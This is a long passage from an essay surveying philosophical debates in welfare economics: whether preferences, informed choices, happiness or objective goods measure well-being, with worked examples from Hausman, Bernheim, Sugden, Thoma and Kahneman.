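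Platitudes sometimes discredit a measure. In one experiment Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Something was wrong with those answers, since everyone agrees that a dime does almost nothing for a person's life. Platitudes also cast doubt on the judgment of the destitute beggar in Amartya Sen's example, who considers his life to be going well. The difficulty arises when no platitude counts against either measure.

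Hersch's main example is the economist Richard Easterlin's 1974 finding that income and happiness are much less closely related across countries and over time than within a single country. Other economists dispute the finding. If it is right, a government that measures welfare by income will value economic growth much more highly than one that measures it by reported happiness. Hersch treats income per head as a measure based on preferences, which is rather loose, because someone who works fewer hours to see more of her children lowers her income by doing what she prefers. In his other, more relevant example, patients who have had a painful medical procedure can prefer the version that involved more pain in total.

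The platitudes are like melting ice and boiling water as tests of a thermometer. Anyone can use the ice and water to find out whether a thermometer is broken, without a theory of heat. But if two thermometers give the same readings in both and different readings in a lukewarm bath, these tests cannot show which is right about the bath.

Hausman has a good reply for many such conflicts, which is that economists can look for what has gone wrong with one of the measures. Suppose people pay more to live in a suburb but report being less satisfied after they move there. Their willingness to pay is poor evidence if they underestimated the commute, and so are their answers if researchers interviewed them during a month of roadworks. An economist can investigate both possibilities without deciding what welfare is.

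Other conflicts would remain however much we investigated. A violinist might understand how exhausting her career will be, choose it because she values playing superbly, and later report low satisfaction with her life. She need not be mistaken in either her choice or her report. Whether she would have been better off as a contented accountant depends on how much excellence and satisfaction contribute to welfare, which theories of welfare disagree about. Hausman can say that economists should not judge such cases. That seems right, but then the evidential view gives no guidance in some of the cases where people disagree most about what is good for them.

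This objection is narrower than Fumagalli's complaint that nobody can tell when preferences are good evidence without a theory of welfare. Hersch can accept that platitudes often show when preferences are good evidence, but he denies that they show which good evidence to follow. He concludes that a policy-maker who wants an answer in every case must adopt a theory of welfare, choose a measure on practical grounds, or stop trying to promote well-being. In a later article, *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch proposes a compromise for public policy that equates well-being with experiences that a person endorses and that are true to how things are. This requires policy-makers to take sides on what welfare is, though he designed it to do so as little as possible.

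Hersch allows that there may be other reasons to rely on preferences, such as greater respect for people's autonomy. But he points out that this would not make preferences a better *measure* of anyone's well-being.

### The chooser's own life

Bernheim appeals to something like autonomy when he writes that "my views about my life are paramount because it is, after all, my life." He does not need to claim that his views are correct. A homeowner is entitled to paint her front door a hideous green, even if her neighbours have better taste.

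In a 2014 discussion of policies that influence people's decisions, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked what happens to the self-respect people invest in their own actions, flawed as these often are, when someone else manipulates so many of their choices for what he believes, perhaps rightly, is their own good. By dignity Waldron meant "an individual's awareness of her own worth as a chooser". His complaint applies to steering people as well as forcing them, even when the steering works. Suppose a canteen manager hides the cakes behind a pillar. A diner who later finds out may be pleased to have lost weight and still resent how it happened. The manager could fairly answer that something had to go behind the pillar. So Waldron's objection seems strongest when someone conceals what he is doing or takes advantage of inattention, and weaker when he just has to put things in some order.

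Sugden reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that a society's rules must be justifiable to each of its citizens. As Thoma explains his view, economists should address their advice to citizens rather than to a government that looks after them, and should show each citizen that a proposal is in her interests. They can do this only by appealing to her interests as she sees them. An economist who tells a devout woman that she would be better off with Sundays free of religion has given her no reason to agree, even if he is right.

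In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) apply the principle of respect for persons to governments that want to promote well-being. They argue that such a government must not assume any view of what well-being is, including the view that it depends on people's own attitudes. It should promote what the people it wants to benefit see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. They call this position pragmatic subjectivism. It is subjectivist only as a rule for making policy, so they can accept that hedonists may be wrong about what is good for them.

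Pragmatic subjectivists defer only to people's "personal welfare values", the values that people themselves regard as bearing on their well-being. The smoker prefers a cigarette now, but she may not think that smoking has any place in a life that goes well for her. Parfit wanted the stranger on the train to recover, but presumably did not think that the recovery would make his own life go better. Pragmatic subjectivists can therefore set aside both preferences on the authority of the people who have them.

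Hersch objects that a government needs to distinguish the values that concern a person's own welfare from her other values, and that this requires a theory of welfare. A mother who values her daughter's success, for example, may regard it as part of her own life going well or as something that matters more than her own life. A natural reply for Haybron and Tiberius is that officials can ask her. This will work if she has a settled opinion. But if she has never thought about it, her answer may depend heavily on how officials word the question, and they may then be relying on a theory of welfare after all.

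Hersch says that Haybron and Tiberius also argue that nobody has access to what is really good for people, so the best anyone can do is collect people's own conceptions of well-being. Unlike the argument from respect, this epistemic reason would lose its force if someone did have better access.

The ethical reason also has limits, and applies most directly to decisions that belong to a single person. When a government decides whether a bypass should go north or south of a town, neither route overrules anyone's decision about how to live. Adding up what residents would pay for each route may be a fair procedure, but respecting people's authority over their own lives does not require it. An official who defers to people only because they are entitled to choose also has no basis for reporting that they are better off.

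### A better-informed observer

Imagine Elena, a retired teacher, plans to sell her flat in the city and move to an island where she used to spend her holidays. Her brother predicts that by February she will be lonely and want to come back. He has made such predictions about Elena and her friends for years, and when they expected something different, he usually turned out to be right, as they later admitted. He has told Elena what he thinks, and she has listened, but she still wants to go.

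If the only reason to defer to Elena was that she knew best, that reason now counts against deferring to her. Hausman's view also implies that there is little reason to satisfy her preference, because on this subject she is not a good enough judge of her own interests for her preference to be reliable evidence of them.

Her brother should be careful, though, about how he reads his record. Suppose he and Elena each predicted whether a hundred of her decisions would turn out well. They agreed about ninety and were right about all of them. They disagreed about the other ten, and he was right about four. His score of 94 out of 100 sounds like a good reason to trust him, but she scored 96 because she was right more often when they disagreed. Only a record such as eight right out of those ten, which would give him a score of 98 and her 92, would justify believing him over her.

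Even with such a record, Elena's brother may be missing something about this particular move. Perhaps she knows that an old friend will be moving to the island too. This is Mill's point about misapplied generalizations. Elena still wants to move after hearing her brother's warning, which is some evidence that he has missed something. If he knows about the friend and still expects Elena to be lonely, there is much less reason to doubt his prediction.

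His record is in predicting what people say afterwards about their decisions. If Elena replies that she would rather be lonely by the sea than comfortable in the city, his prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't show that she has made a mistake. To conclude that the move will be bad for her, he has to assume that company contributes more to her welfare than living where she wants.

Suppose, however, that her brother is right on every count, and that Elena will be worse off on any reasonable view of welfare. The ethical reason to defer to her need not become any weaker, because her authority over her own life never depended on how well she could predict it. Her brother should believe that she is making a mistake. He may tell her so, show her his record and ask her to rent the flat out for a year before selling it, but he must not hide the estate agent's letters.

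It matters that Elena has heard the warning. The woman who doesn't know about the arsenic has not decided to drink poison, so a bystander who knocks the glass from her hand does not overrule her. He would overrule her if she knew and wanted to drink it to save millions of people. Some people will think he should stop her even then, because her life matters more than her authority over it. One can accept the ethical reason to defer and still hold that a large enough loss outweighs it, but Elena risks less than the woman does, because she can move back.

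Under pragmatic subjectivism, if Elena regards company as central to her life going well but fails to see that the island will deprive her of it, her own values count against the move she prefers. A public agency following Haybron and Tiberius would then have some reason to make staying easier for her, for instance by paying for a lift in her building. But their view concerns which conception of well-being a government should promote, and does not by itself entitle the agency to stop her from leaving. When an observer knows more than a person does about what her choice will bring, respecting her values can therefore require something different from respecting her decision.

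### A system that predicts satisfaction

Software could take the brother's place. A viewer on a streaming service picks a documentary about a famine. Based on years of her ratings, the service's recommender system predicts that she would give the documentary two stars out of five and a new comedy four. In past trials, the system has predicted her ratings more accurately than she has.

Mill's complaint about generalizations has less force here than it had against Victorian officials, because the prediction draws on this viewer's own history. Hayek's point about circumstances still has some force, because her ratings don't reveal that her daughter starts work for a famine relief agency on Monday. Even a perfect prediction of her ratings would not solve Hersch's problem, because it would not show whether her ratings or her choices are the better guide to her welfare. She may expect to find the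 documentary miserable and still think it worth watching. Mill's remark about motive also applies, because the viewer has to live with how she spends her evening, while the company may earn more if she keeps watching.

Suppose, though, that she only wants an enjoyable evening and has misjudged which programme would give her one. The developers then have no epistemic reason to prefer her choice to the prediction. They could display the predicted ratings beside the titles, so that she could use the system's accurate predictions and still decide for herself. If they made the documentary hard to find, they would be doing what the canteen manager did with the cakes. If they played the comedy instead, they would be overruling her, even if she enjoyed it.

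The developers cannot decide what to put at the top of the screen just by deferring to the viewer, because something has to go there before she chooses. Pragmatic subjectivism offers some guidance, because they could ask her what she wants from the service. She might answer that she wants to understand the world better and that she watches too many comedies. A system built only to maximize her satisfaction ratings would then serve her badly by her own standards, even if all its predictions were correct.

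She can also let the service choose for her. If she is tired and asks it to put on whatever she is likely to enjoy most, it should play the comedy, for both epistemic and ethical reasons. Her request covers only that evening, so it does not entitle the company to replace the documentary she selects the following week.

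## The view that only well-informed choices deserve deference

In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students how much a coffee mug was worth to them. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug as a gift and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups were therefore choosing whether to leave with a mug or with money. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report that the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It is hard to see why briefly owning a mug should more than double what it is worth to someone, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

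Results like this gave rise to behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge how policies affect people's welfare while accepting that their choices are sometimes inconsistent or mistaken. Most economists in the field still want to defer to the people concerned, so they defer to some choices and not to others, but they disagree about how to tell which choices deserve deference.

### Subtracting the bias

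One method assumes that people have coherent preferences, but that some bias distorts them when they choose. The economist estimates both the preferences and the bias from what a person does, then works out what the person would have chosen without the bias. The result is the person's "true" or "latent" preference, which the economist uses to measure welfare. Hausman calls this preference purification.

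Suppose Norman can buy a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads. He will pay up to $6 after a run of tails, because he thinks heads is due, but only $4 after a run of heads. If he values a ticket at its average payoff, he is acting as though the chance of heads were 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin showed how to recover mistaken beliefs from bets of this kind. If Norman's beliefs are replaced with the true chance of 50%, the ticket is worth $5 to him.

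This works well for coins, because the true chance is known and nobody doubts that Norman wants the money, but other cases are harder. Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed fitting those answers to prospect theory, a model in which people give extra weight to losses and misjudge probabilities, and then removing both tendencies before the doctor acts on the preferences that remain. But a patient who dreads losing the health she has may regard that dread as part of what she cares about, and the doctor cannot tell from her answers alone that it is a bias.

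Bernheim accepts the method where economists understand the decision process well, but he thinks they seldom do. Several models often fit the same choices, and even a single model can support conflicting conclusions about welfare. He also distrusts claims that a bias is present in every setting. If Norman never orders salad, an economist could claim that he truly prefers it and that habit keeps him from ordering it. Bernheim sees no reason to believe that salad would be better for Norman, by Norman's own judgment, unless he orders it in some setting where the habit doesn't affect him.

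For the coin, Bernheim can reach the same answer without estimating Norman's beliefs. An experimenter renames the two sides before every toss, calling them cats and dogs, then Wilma and Fred, without telling Norman which name belongs to which side. Norman can no longer think that one side is due, so the fallacy no longer affects what he pays for a ticket.

### Bernheim's revised premises

Bernheim does not look for true preferences at all. In his view, people often weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose, and they may weigh them differently on different occasions. He therefore drops the premise that coherent, stable preferences govern people's judgments, and revises the other two:

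- **Premise A:** Each person is the best arbiter of her own well-being when her judgment is direct, or when it is indirect but correctly informed.
- **Premise B:** People who make a choice are trying to benefit themselves, and take whatever they judge will do most for their well-being.

A direct judgment concerns outcomes that a person values for their own sake, and an indirect judgment concerns the means to them. Bernheim imagines that Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box. Her mistake is in her indirect judgment about the boxes, not in her direct judgment about fruit. Bernheim thinks behavioural research has found many errors about means and none about ends. In his view, a critic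 who says that Norma likes bananas too much is only expressing a different opinion about what makes a good life.

Bernheim grants the objection that fruit is also a means, since Norma ultimately wants to enjoy eating it. But if she has eaten enough apples, pears and bananas to know what each is like, her choice between open boxes is correctly informed and still deserves deference.

Premise B deals less well with sacrifices, which were already a problem for the old premises. A correctly informed person can still make one, as Jill did when she kept her promise and drank water, knowing exactly what she was missing. Bernheim's revisions screen out misinformed choices, but an economist would need another way to screen out unselfish ones.

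### What counts as a mistake

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. They also infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. This is circular, because they need to know the preferences to identify the mistakes, and vice versa.

Bernheim escapes the circle by asking what the chooser understood. On his definition, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

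1. The person was relying on a picture of her options, or of what they lead to, that conflicts with information available to her. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
2. In a setting where she doesn't misunderstand the options in this way, she would choose a different one of them.

The second condition is there because people can choose correctly even when their beliefs are wrong. If Norma had liked pears more than apples, she would have been right to take the yellow box, despite her bad memory. An economist can apply the definition without knowing beforehand which fruit she prefers. He can ask her what she thinks is in the boxes, open them, and see whether she changes her choice.

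In another of Bernheim's examples, an American visitor to London looks only to the left before stepping into the road, although he knows that the traffic comes from the right. His misjudgment conflicts with what he knows, and he would have waited if he had seen a bus coming. Regret alone would not prove a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind, but if she says she thought the box contained bananas, the economist can identify her mistake.

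The definition is narrower than Premise A because it counts a choice as a mistake only if the choice conflicts with information the person had. The office worker who ordered pasta made a mistake, because the screen showed her the curry and she would have chosen it if she had been paying attention. But suppose she had ordered the curry, and nothing available to her mentioned the ingredient that would make her ill. Premise A would give no reason to defer to her choice, since it would not have been correctly informed, but the choice would not count as a mistake. An economist who wants to recommend the soup must count information she could not have got, and must again decide how much information is enough.

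Bernheim sets a high standard of proof. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the till adds it. The researchers surveyed people leaving the store and found that they knew about the tax. Perhaps the shoppers didn't think of the tax as they chose, or perhaps the new tags made them think harder about what else they could do with the money. Bernheim objects that the researchers assume the first explanation without proving it.

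He also uses the definition to assess nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding anything. Thaler and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended them under the name "libertarian paternalism". Suppose Norman knows little about finance and, left to himself, would save nothing. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would lead him to save 10% of his income, though they would teach him nothing. An adviser who explained the consequences without recommending anything would lead him to save 8%. After talking to the adviser, he would also choose saving 10% over saving nothing, if those were the only options. Bernheim concludes that the best policy is to give Norman the advice, but that if advice for everyone costs too much, the advertisements are better than nothing. The argument relies on what Norman would choose if he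 understood his options, so the government doesn't need its own opinion about how much he ought to save.

### Ranking options when informed choices conflict

Even after an economist has removed the mistakes, the remaining choices may disagree. Bernheim's procedure allows for this. Let *C(X, f)* stand for what a person takes from menu *X* in frame *f*. The economist then proceeds in two steps:

1. Collect the combinations of menu and frame in which the person's choice merits deference. Call this collection *D*.
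2. Rank *x* above *y* if *D* contains no case in which *x* was available and she took *y*.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest separating the frame from the options by asking what would change if somebody else made a consumer's choice for her. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The moment when she decides is a fact about her choosing, so they treat it as part of the frame.

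Suppose Norma faces every possible menu of apples, pears and bananas twice, once with pears at the top of the list whenever they are on offer, and once with bananas at the top:

| On offer | Norma's choice, pears at the top | Norma's choice, bananas at the top |
|---|---|---|
| apple, pear | apple | apple |
| apple, banana | apple | apple |
| pear, banana | pear | banana |
| apple, pear, banana | apple | apple |

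She never takes a pear or a banana when she could have an apple, so the apple ranks above both. She once takes a banana when a pear is on offer, and at other times takes a pear when a banana is on offer, so neither ranks above the other. If a policy replaces her pear with an apple, she is better off. If it replaces her pear with a banana, the economist should say that he cannot tell whether she is better off. But suppose eye-tracking shows that she never looked at the pear when she took the banana, and suppose she would have taken the pear if she had. The economist then removes that choice in the first step, and the pear ranks above the banana.

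Bernheim proves that no other ranking meets three conditions: it must contain no cycles, it must place *x* above *y* whenever she never chooses *y* with *x* available, and it must never imply that she could have done better in a choice that survived the first step. The proof is short. The second condition requires every comparison that the rule makes. The third rules out any others, because placing *x* above *y* when she once chose *y* with *x* available would imply that the choice was a mistake, and the first step has already removed the mistakes.

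Circles cannot arise as long as *D* includes a choice from every menu. If A were ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, then on a menu of all three, each option would have another ranked above it, which means that she would never take it. She would therefore take nothing from that menu, which contradicts the assumption that *D* includes a choice from it.

The rule can rank options even for the diner who took salad over a sandwich, the sandwich over soup, and soup over salad. Suppose she took the salad when offered all three. Salad then ranks above the sandwich, because she never takes the sandwich when salad is available, and the sandwich ranks above soup, because she never takes soup when the sandwich is available. Neither salad nor soup ranks above the other, because she has chosen each when both were available. This is odd, since if salad is better for her than a sandwich, and a sandwich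 is better for her than soup, then salad ought to be better for her than soup. The ranking is easier to accept as a record of where her choices give clear guidance than as a complete account of what is better for her.

The same approach can produce values in money. Bernheim considers someone whose price for giving up an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on the frame, and whose choices all merit deference. Owning the object is then worth between $3 and $5 to her. If the cost falls inside that range, the economist can't say whether the benefit exceeds it, as with the bus service that someone valued at between £4 and £9 a month.

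If many policies fall inside such ranges, the method will not be much use. Bernheim reports one case in which the uncertainty turned out to be small. American employers often enrol workers in a pension plan at a default contribution rate, which the workers are free to change. So many leave it alone that changing it seems to be a great burden for them. In a study with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, Bernheim found that the best default depended surprisingly little on whether economists treat this apparent burden as real or attribute it to something like inattention. Only workers who change their contributions bear the burden, and they behave as though it is fairly small. Bernheim grants that in other cases the range may be too wide to guide policy, and says that economists should then look for better evidence of mistakes.

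### A worked case: compound interest

Suppose Norman can buy one of two assets. The first is a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. The second is a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97, these are two descriptions of nearly the same payoff. Someone who forgot that interest itself earns interest would add 60 cents a day and expect only $19 from the first.

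Suppose Norman would pay up to $20 for the promise but only $16 for the investment. He may have made a mistake, or the two descriptions may lead him to think differently about waiting for his money. The economist therefore tests whether Norman understands compound interest. If he fails, the economist discards his valuation of the investment and keeps his valuation of the promise, so the investment is worth $20 to him. If he passes and shows no other sign of confusion, both valuations stand, and the investment is worth between $16 and $20 to him.

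If Norman fails the test, the two valuations also limit how much his confusion can cost him. At a price of $18, he turns down something worth $20 to him and loses $2. His largest possible loss is just under $4, at a price just above $16. He chooses correctly when he buys the investment below $16 and when he refuses it above $20.

His average loss depends on the prices he faces. If every price between $8 and $24 is equally likely, a quarter of them fall between $16 and $20, where he loses $2 on average, so his expected loss is 50 cents. If the gap between his valuations were $2 instead of $4, only an eighth of the prices would cause a loss, averaging $1, and his expected loss would be 12.5 cents. The expected loss varies with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the loss to a quarter.

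Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi used pairs of assets like these to find out whether financial education helps people choose. They compared groups who received different lessons with a group who received none. The main lesson substantially improved people's understanding of compound interest, and people said they used what they had learned. On the whole they also offered more for investments with compounding, which seemed to correct a common tendency to underestimate it. But their choices did not leave them better off overall. The lesson's explanation improved their knowledge, but only its motivational rhetoric changed what they were willing to pay, and it did so indiscriminately.

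For example, suppose two students would each pay $20 for the plain promise. Before the lesson, one offers $16 for the investment and the other offers $20. Afterwards, the first still offers $16, but the second has become enthusiastic and offers $24. Their average offer has risen from $18 to the correct $20, but the first student is no better off and the second may now pay too much.

The experiment supports Bernheim's view that economists cannot assume that educated choices are good ones. It also suggests a difficulty for his method, because people can learn how compound interest works and still not apply it when they decide what to pay. A low test score can give an economist reason to discard a choice, but the economist cannot infer from a high score that the choice was well informed.

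### How much the distinction between means and ends protects

Sunstein shares Bernheim's wish to respect informed choices, but he doubts that deference to direct judgments would restrain a government much. Norma presumably prefers apples because she expects them to taste better or be healthier, and she could be wrong about either. One could say that her real aim is a good snack, a good afternoon, or a good life. If it is a good life, nearly everything governments regulate is a means to it, so an official could accept her aim and still overrule her choice of food, car or pension.

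Premise A protects more choices than this suggests, because it also covers correctly informed judgments about means. If Norma knows what apples taste like and what they do to her, the official has no grounds for overruling her, however her aim is described. But the description affects how much she has to know. Most people know what an apple tastes like, but very few know whether a career in law will give them a good life. If the aim is always a good life, few important choices are correctly informed, so few deserve deference on this view.

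Sunstein also argues that people can be wrong about ends. Someone might die young for something that was not worth it on any plausible account of welfare. Bernheim treats such criticism as a difference of opinion, but Sunstein points out that the critic may have evidence about how such lives turn out, or a worked-out account of what makes a life good.

Bernheim can accept the evidence. If a smoker does not know what smoking is likely to do to her, her choice is misinformed and he does not defer to it. If she does know, her critic must rely on a theory of welfare, which Bernheim hopes to do without. But Premise A is itself a claim about welfare, and behavioural research could not establish it. Even if Rawls's grass-counter passes every test of understanding that an economist can devise, anyone who thinks he is wasting his life will still deny that he is the best arbiter of his own well-being.

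Sunstein prefers a presumption that people are the best judges of their own welfare when they have adequate information and are sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Others can rebut the presumption, though he urges caution. A well-informed choice can still be biased. A woman might resolve in the morning to skip dessert, then eat cake in the evening, knowing its effects. Sunstein would probably suspect present bias, which means giving too much weight to the moment. Bernheim wonders whether economists who always favour the long view are workaholics recommending their own way of life. He and Rangel observe that some people trust the earlier decision because it was free of temptation, while others trust the later one because enjoyment is hard to appreciate from a distance. They would count both decisions and accept leaving the two options unranked.

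### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues criticize preference purification on different grounds, arguing that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, but the shell interferes with acting on them. Psychologists can explain how the shell works, including lapses of attention, but nobody explains how the inner agent forms its preferences or why they should be coherent.

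They imagine a being called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information anyone has ever published. In every other way he is like an ordinary man named Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. The display may influence SuperReasoner too. He knows everything about the cake's taste and calories, but he cannot work out from this how much a moment's pleasure matters compared with his waistline. Seeing the cake may bring the pleasure to mind and lead him to choose it, just as it does for Joe. If so, Joe's dependence on the display does not show that he has reasoned badly.

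They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical gas and electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than she needs to makes a mistake, because everyone can agree that the cheaper deal is better. There is no comparable standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar.

Hausman suggested that Joe might truly prefer fruit to cake if he cares in general about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, later acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse purification, but they replied that Joe may also value small pleasures and a little spontaneity. In front of the mirror, Joe regrets the cake because he is looking at his waist, and his judgment there is not obviously better than it was at the counter.

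In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches tries to give Joe a firmer standard. He supposes that Joe has a stable commitment to his health, which he endorses on reflection, and so adopts a plan for eating well. If Joe then takes the cake, he fails by his own standard, which does not change with the display. This seems right for someone who really has such a commitment, and explaining it doesn't require a perfectly rational inner agent. But DesRoches grants that it does not cover every choice, and a record of what Joe ate would not show whether he had broken a plan or never made one.

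Infante and colleagues think Bernheim and Rangel's approach resembles purification because it discards choices made with impaired reasoning and then ranks options only where the remaining choices do not depend on context. If people's choices vary with context, why should the measure of their welfare exclude it?

Thoma answers that Bernheim needs neither an inner agent nor latent preferences. She starts from people's desires about the features of things. Suppose a customer wants a snack that is healthy, tasty and cheap. One snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. The customer's desires may be too vague to settle how much money better taste is worth. If she takes whichever snack is at eye level, she makes no mistake, because each balances her desires reasonably. But if she never takes liquorice, wherever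 it is placed, it seems to serve her desires worse than the alternatives however she balances them.

On this reading, the ranking leaves context out only where the customer's choices show that context doesn't matter. Where it matters, there may be no fact about which snack is better for her, or the economist may lack the evidence to say. Thoma thinks the economist should stay silent in both cases, because anyone who wants to overrule a choice should have to prove that it was a mistake.

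This convincingly answers the charge that Bernheim relies on an inner agent, but it assumes that the economist has seen the customer choose in a good variety of contexts. Bernheim and Rangel's formal conditions require a choice from every menu, but one frame for each menu is enough. If a cafeteria always puts the cake at eye level and the fruit behind a pillar, its customers may never take fruit when cake is available. Cake will then rank unambiguously above fruit, even though moving the fruit might have reversed their choice.

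Thoma questions why economists should accept people's mistakes about ends but correct their mistakes about means, if they defer to people out of respect for their autonomy and not because people know best. Part of the answer is that economists who find a mistake need not overrule the person's choice. An economist who discovers that Norman undervalues compound interest can describe the investment to him as a promise of $24 and let him decide. Buying it on his behalf would need a further justification.

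### Opportunity instead of welfare

Sugden's more radical conclusion, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is that economists should rank the sets of options open to people instead of the things they choose. His opportunity criterion counts a change as an improvement for a person if she keeps all her old options and gains at least one new one. If Norma can have an apple or a pear, offering her a banana as well is an improvement. Replacing the pear with a banana is neither better nor worse by this criterion, because neither set of options contains the other.

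The criterion doesn't require Norma to have stable preferences. Whatever she turns out to want, she can get it from the larger menu if she could get it from the smaller one. This suits Sugden's aim of justifying a society's rules to each citizen, even one who knows that her preferences are inconsistent.

Sugden's opportunity criterion gives even less guidance than Bernheim's ranking in some cases. If a policy replaces Norma's pear with an apple, Bernheim can say that she is better off, but Sugden's criterion does not determine whether the change is an improvement. It also can't help a cafeteria manager decide where to put the cake, because moving the cake adds nothing to the menu. Thoma therefore doubts that it is more helpful than the criterion Sugden wants to replace. In a later reply to critics, Sugden extends a stronger version of his criterion to compare how much opportunity different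 economic regimes provide.

Sugden called Bernheim and Rangel's instruction to live with ambiguity "rather unhelpful". Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replied that a range of values can still guide policy. Bernheim added that Sugden had since expressed regret for the remark, because Sugden's own book accepts that imprecise preferences may yield imprecise measures of costs and benefits.

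A larger menu can also make someone worse off in their own judgment. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norman is on a diet and gets irritated when he has to turn down fattening dishes. If his restaurant adds pizza to a menu of pasta and salad, his opportunities grow, but he may enjoy his salad less. Sugden can reply that this example concerns Norman's welfare, and that his own approach puts opportunity before welfare. But Sugden also wants to justify the rules to each citizen, and Norman might prefer to eat at a restaurant that doesn't serve pizza.

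## The view that welfare should be judged by happiness or by objective goods

When pizza is added to the menu, Norman still eats the same salad but enjoys his lunch less. An economist who records only what Norman orders cannot detect this change. Some economists and psychologists therefore judge welfare by how people feel. Others, among them Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judge it by whether people can be healthy, get an education and take part in the life of their community, even if they have learned not to want these things.

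### Decision utility and experienced utility

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now use it for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from her choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first "experienced utility" and the second "decision utility". They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

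Economists ignored experienced utility because they thought nobody could measure it. They also thought nobody needed to, because rational people who want pleasure would choose whatever gave them the most of it.

In reply to the first, Kahneman and colleagues point out that loudness and warmth are just as private as pain, yet psychologists measure them. They can because the intensity people report depends on the physical stimulus in much the same way from one person to the next. The same is true of the pleasure of sugary drinks and the pain of electric shocks.

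Their reply to the second comes from studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful. Patients in a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. The procedure lasted 23 minutes on average and its length varied widely, but length had almost no correlation (0.03) with the later ratings. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments predicted them much better (0.67).

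Suppose a patient's pain is 4, then 6, then 8 over three minutes. The total is 18, and the average of the peak and the end is 8. If the doctor adds a fourth minute at a pain of 3, the total rises to 21 but the average of the peak and the end falls to 5.5, so the patient suffers more but remembers the procedure as less bad. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them, and those patients judged the procedure more favourably. In other experiments, people generally chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered as better, so their choices did not minimize their pain.

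To call the longer procedure worse, one needs a way to add up its moments. Kahneman and colleagues weight every moment equally, regardless of when it occurs. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that such sums make sense only if the measurements capture everything relevant about how each moment feels, and if the episode is independent of others. The total for a single procedure leaves out that a patient who remembers the examination as milder may be more willing to return for the next one, which could save her life.

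Kahneman and colleagues also say that their analysis applies only where a separate value judgment makes experience the right standard. Experience seems a reasonable standard for a medical procedure, where most patients want an accurate result and as little pain as possible, but it is less clearly the right one for a career or a marriage.

Hedonists apply that standard to the whole of life. They avoid the preference theory's difficulties with Parfit's stranger and the addicted woman, but the case of undetected deception is still a problem for them. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, holds that economists would do better to keep measuring preference satisfaction, because the objections to identifying welfare with happiness are so serious and the notion of happiness is so ambiguous.

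### Asking people how they feel

Most researchers measure self-reported well-being by asking people how happy they are or how satisfied they are with their lives. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, accept that people usually construct their answers on the spot, and that mood and earlier questions influence them. When researchers asked 218 women in Texas about their life satisfaction twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59. For questions about education or earnings, the correlation is typically about 0.90.

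People's answers to questions about life satisfaction still carry information. When researchers exposed volunteers to a cold virus, those who had reported being more satisfied with their lives were less likely to fall ill. Accidental influences on the answers, such as finding a dime on the photocopier, should also tend to cancel out in large samples.

Researchers can measure experience more directly by reducing the role of judgment and memory. In experience sampling, a handheld device prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which is cheaper, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness, worry and anger during each one, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").

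Kahneman and Krueger propose summarizing such reports with the U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. USC Dornsife's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) defines a state as unpleasant if its strongest emotion is negative. If a woman is awake for 16 hours, and frustration or worry is her strongest feeling for four of them, her U-index is 25%. Rating all her emotions higher than other people do wouldn't change her U-index, because it depends only on which emotion was strongest. But this also means that an hour of mild boredom counts the same as an hour of agony.

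### Bernheim's objections and the replies

Bernheim thinks people weigh up their experience only when they have to. If so, a man who is worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite may have no overall feeling of well-being to report. A policy-maker choosing on Norma's behalf has to weigh things up to select what is best for her. Norma does the same when she chooses her lunch, but when she answers a survey she is deciding what to say.

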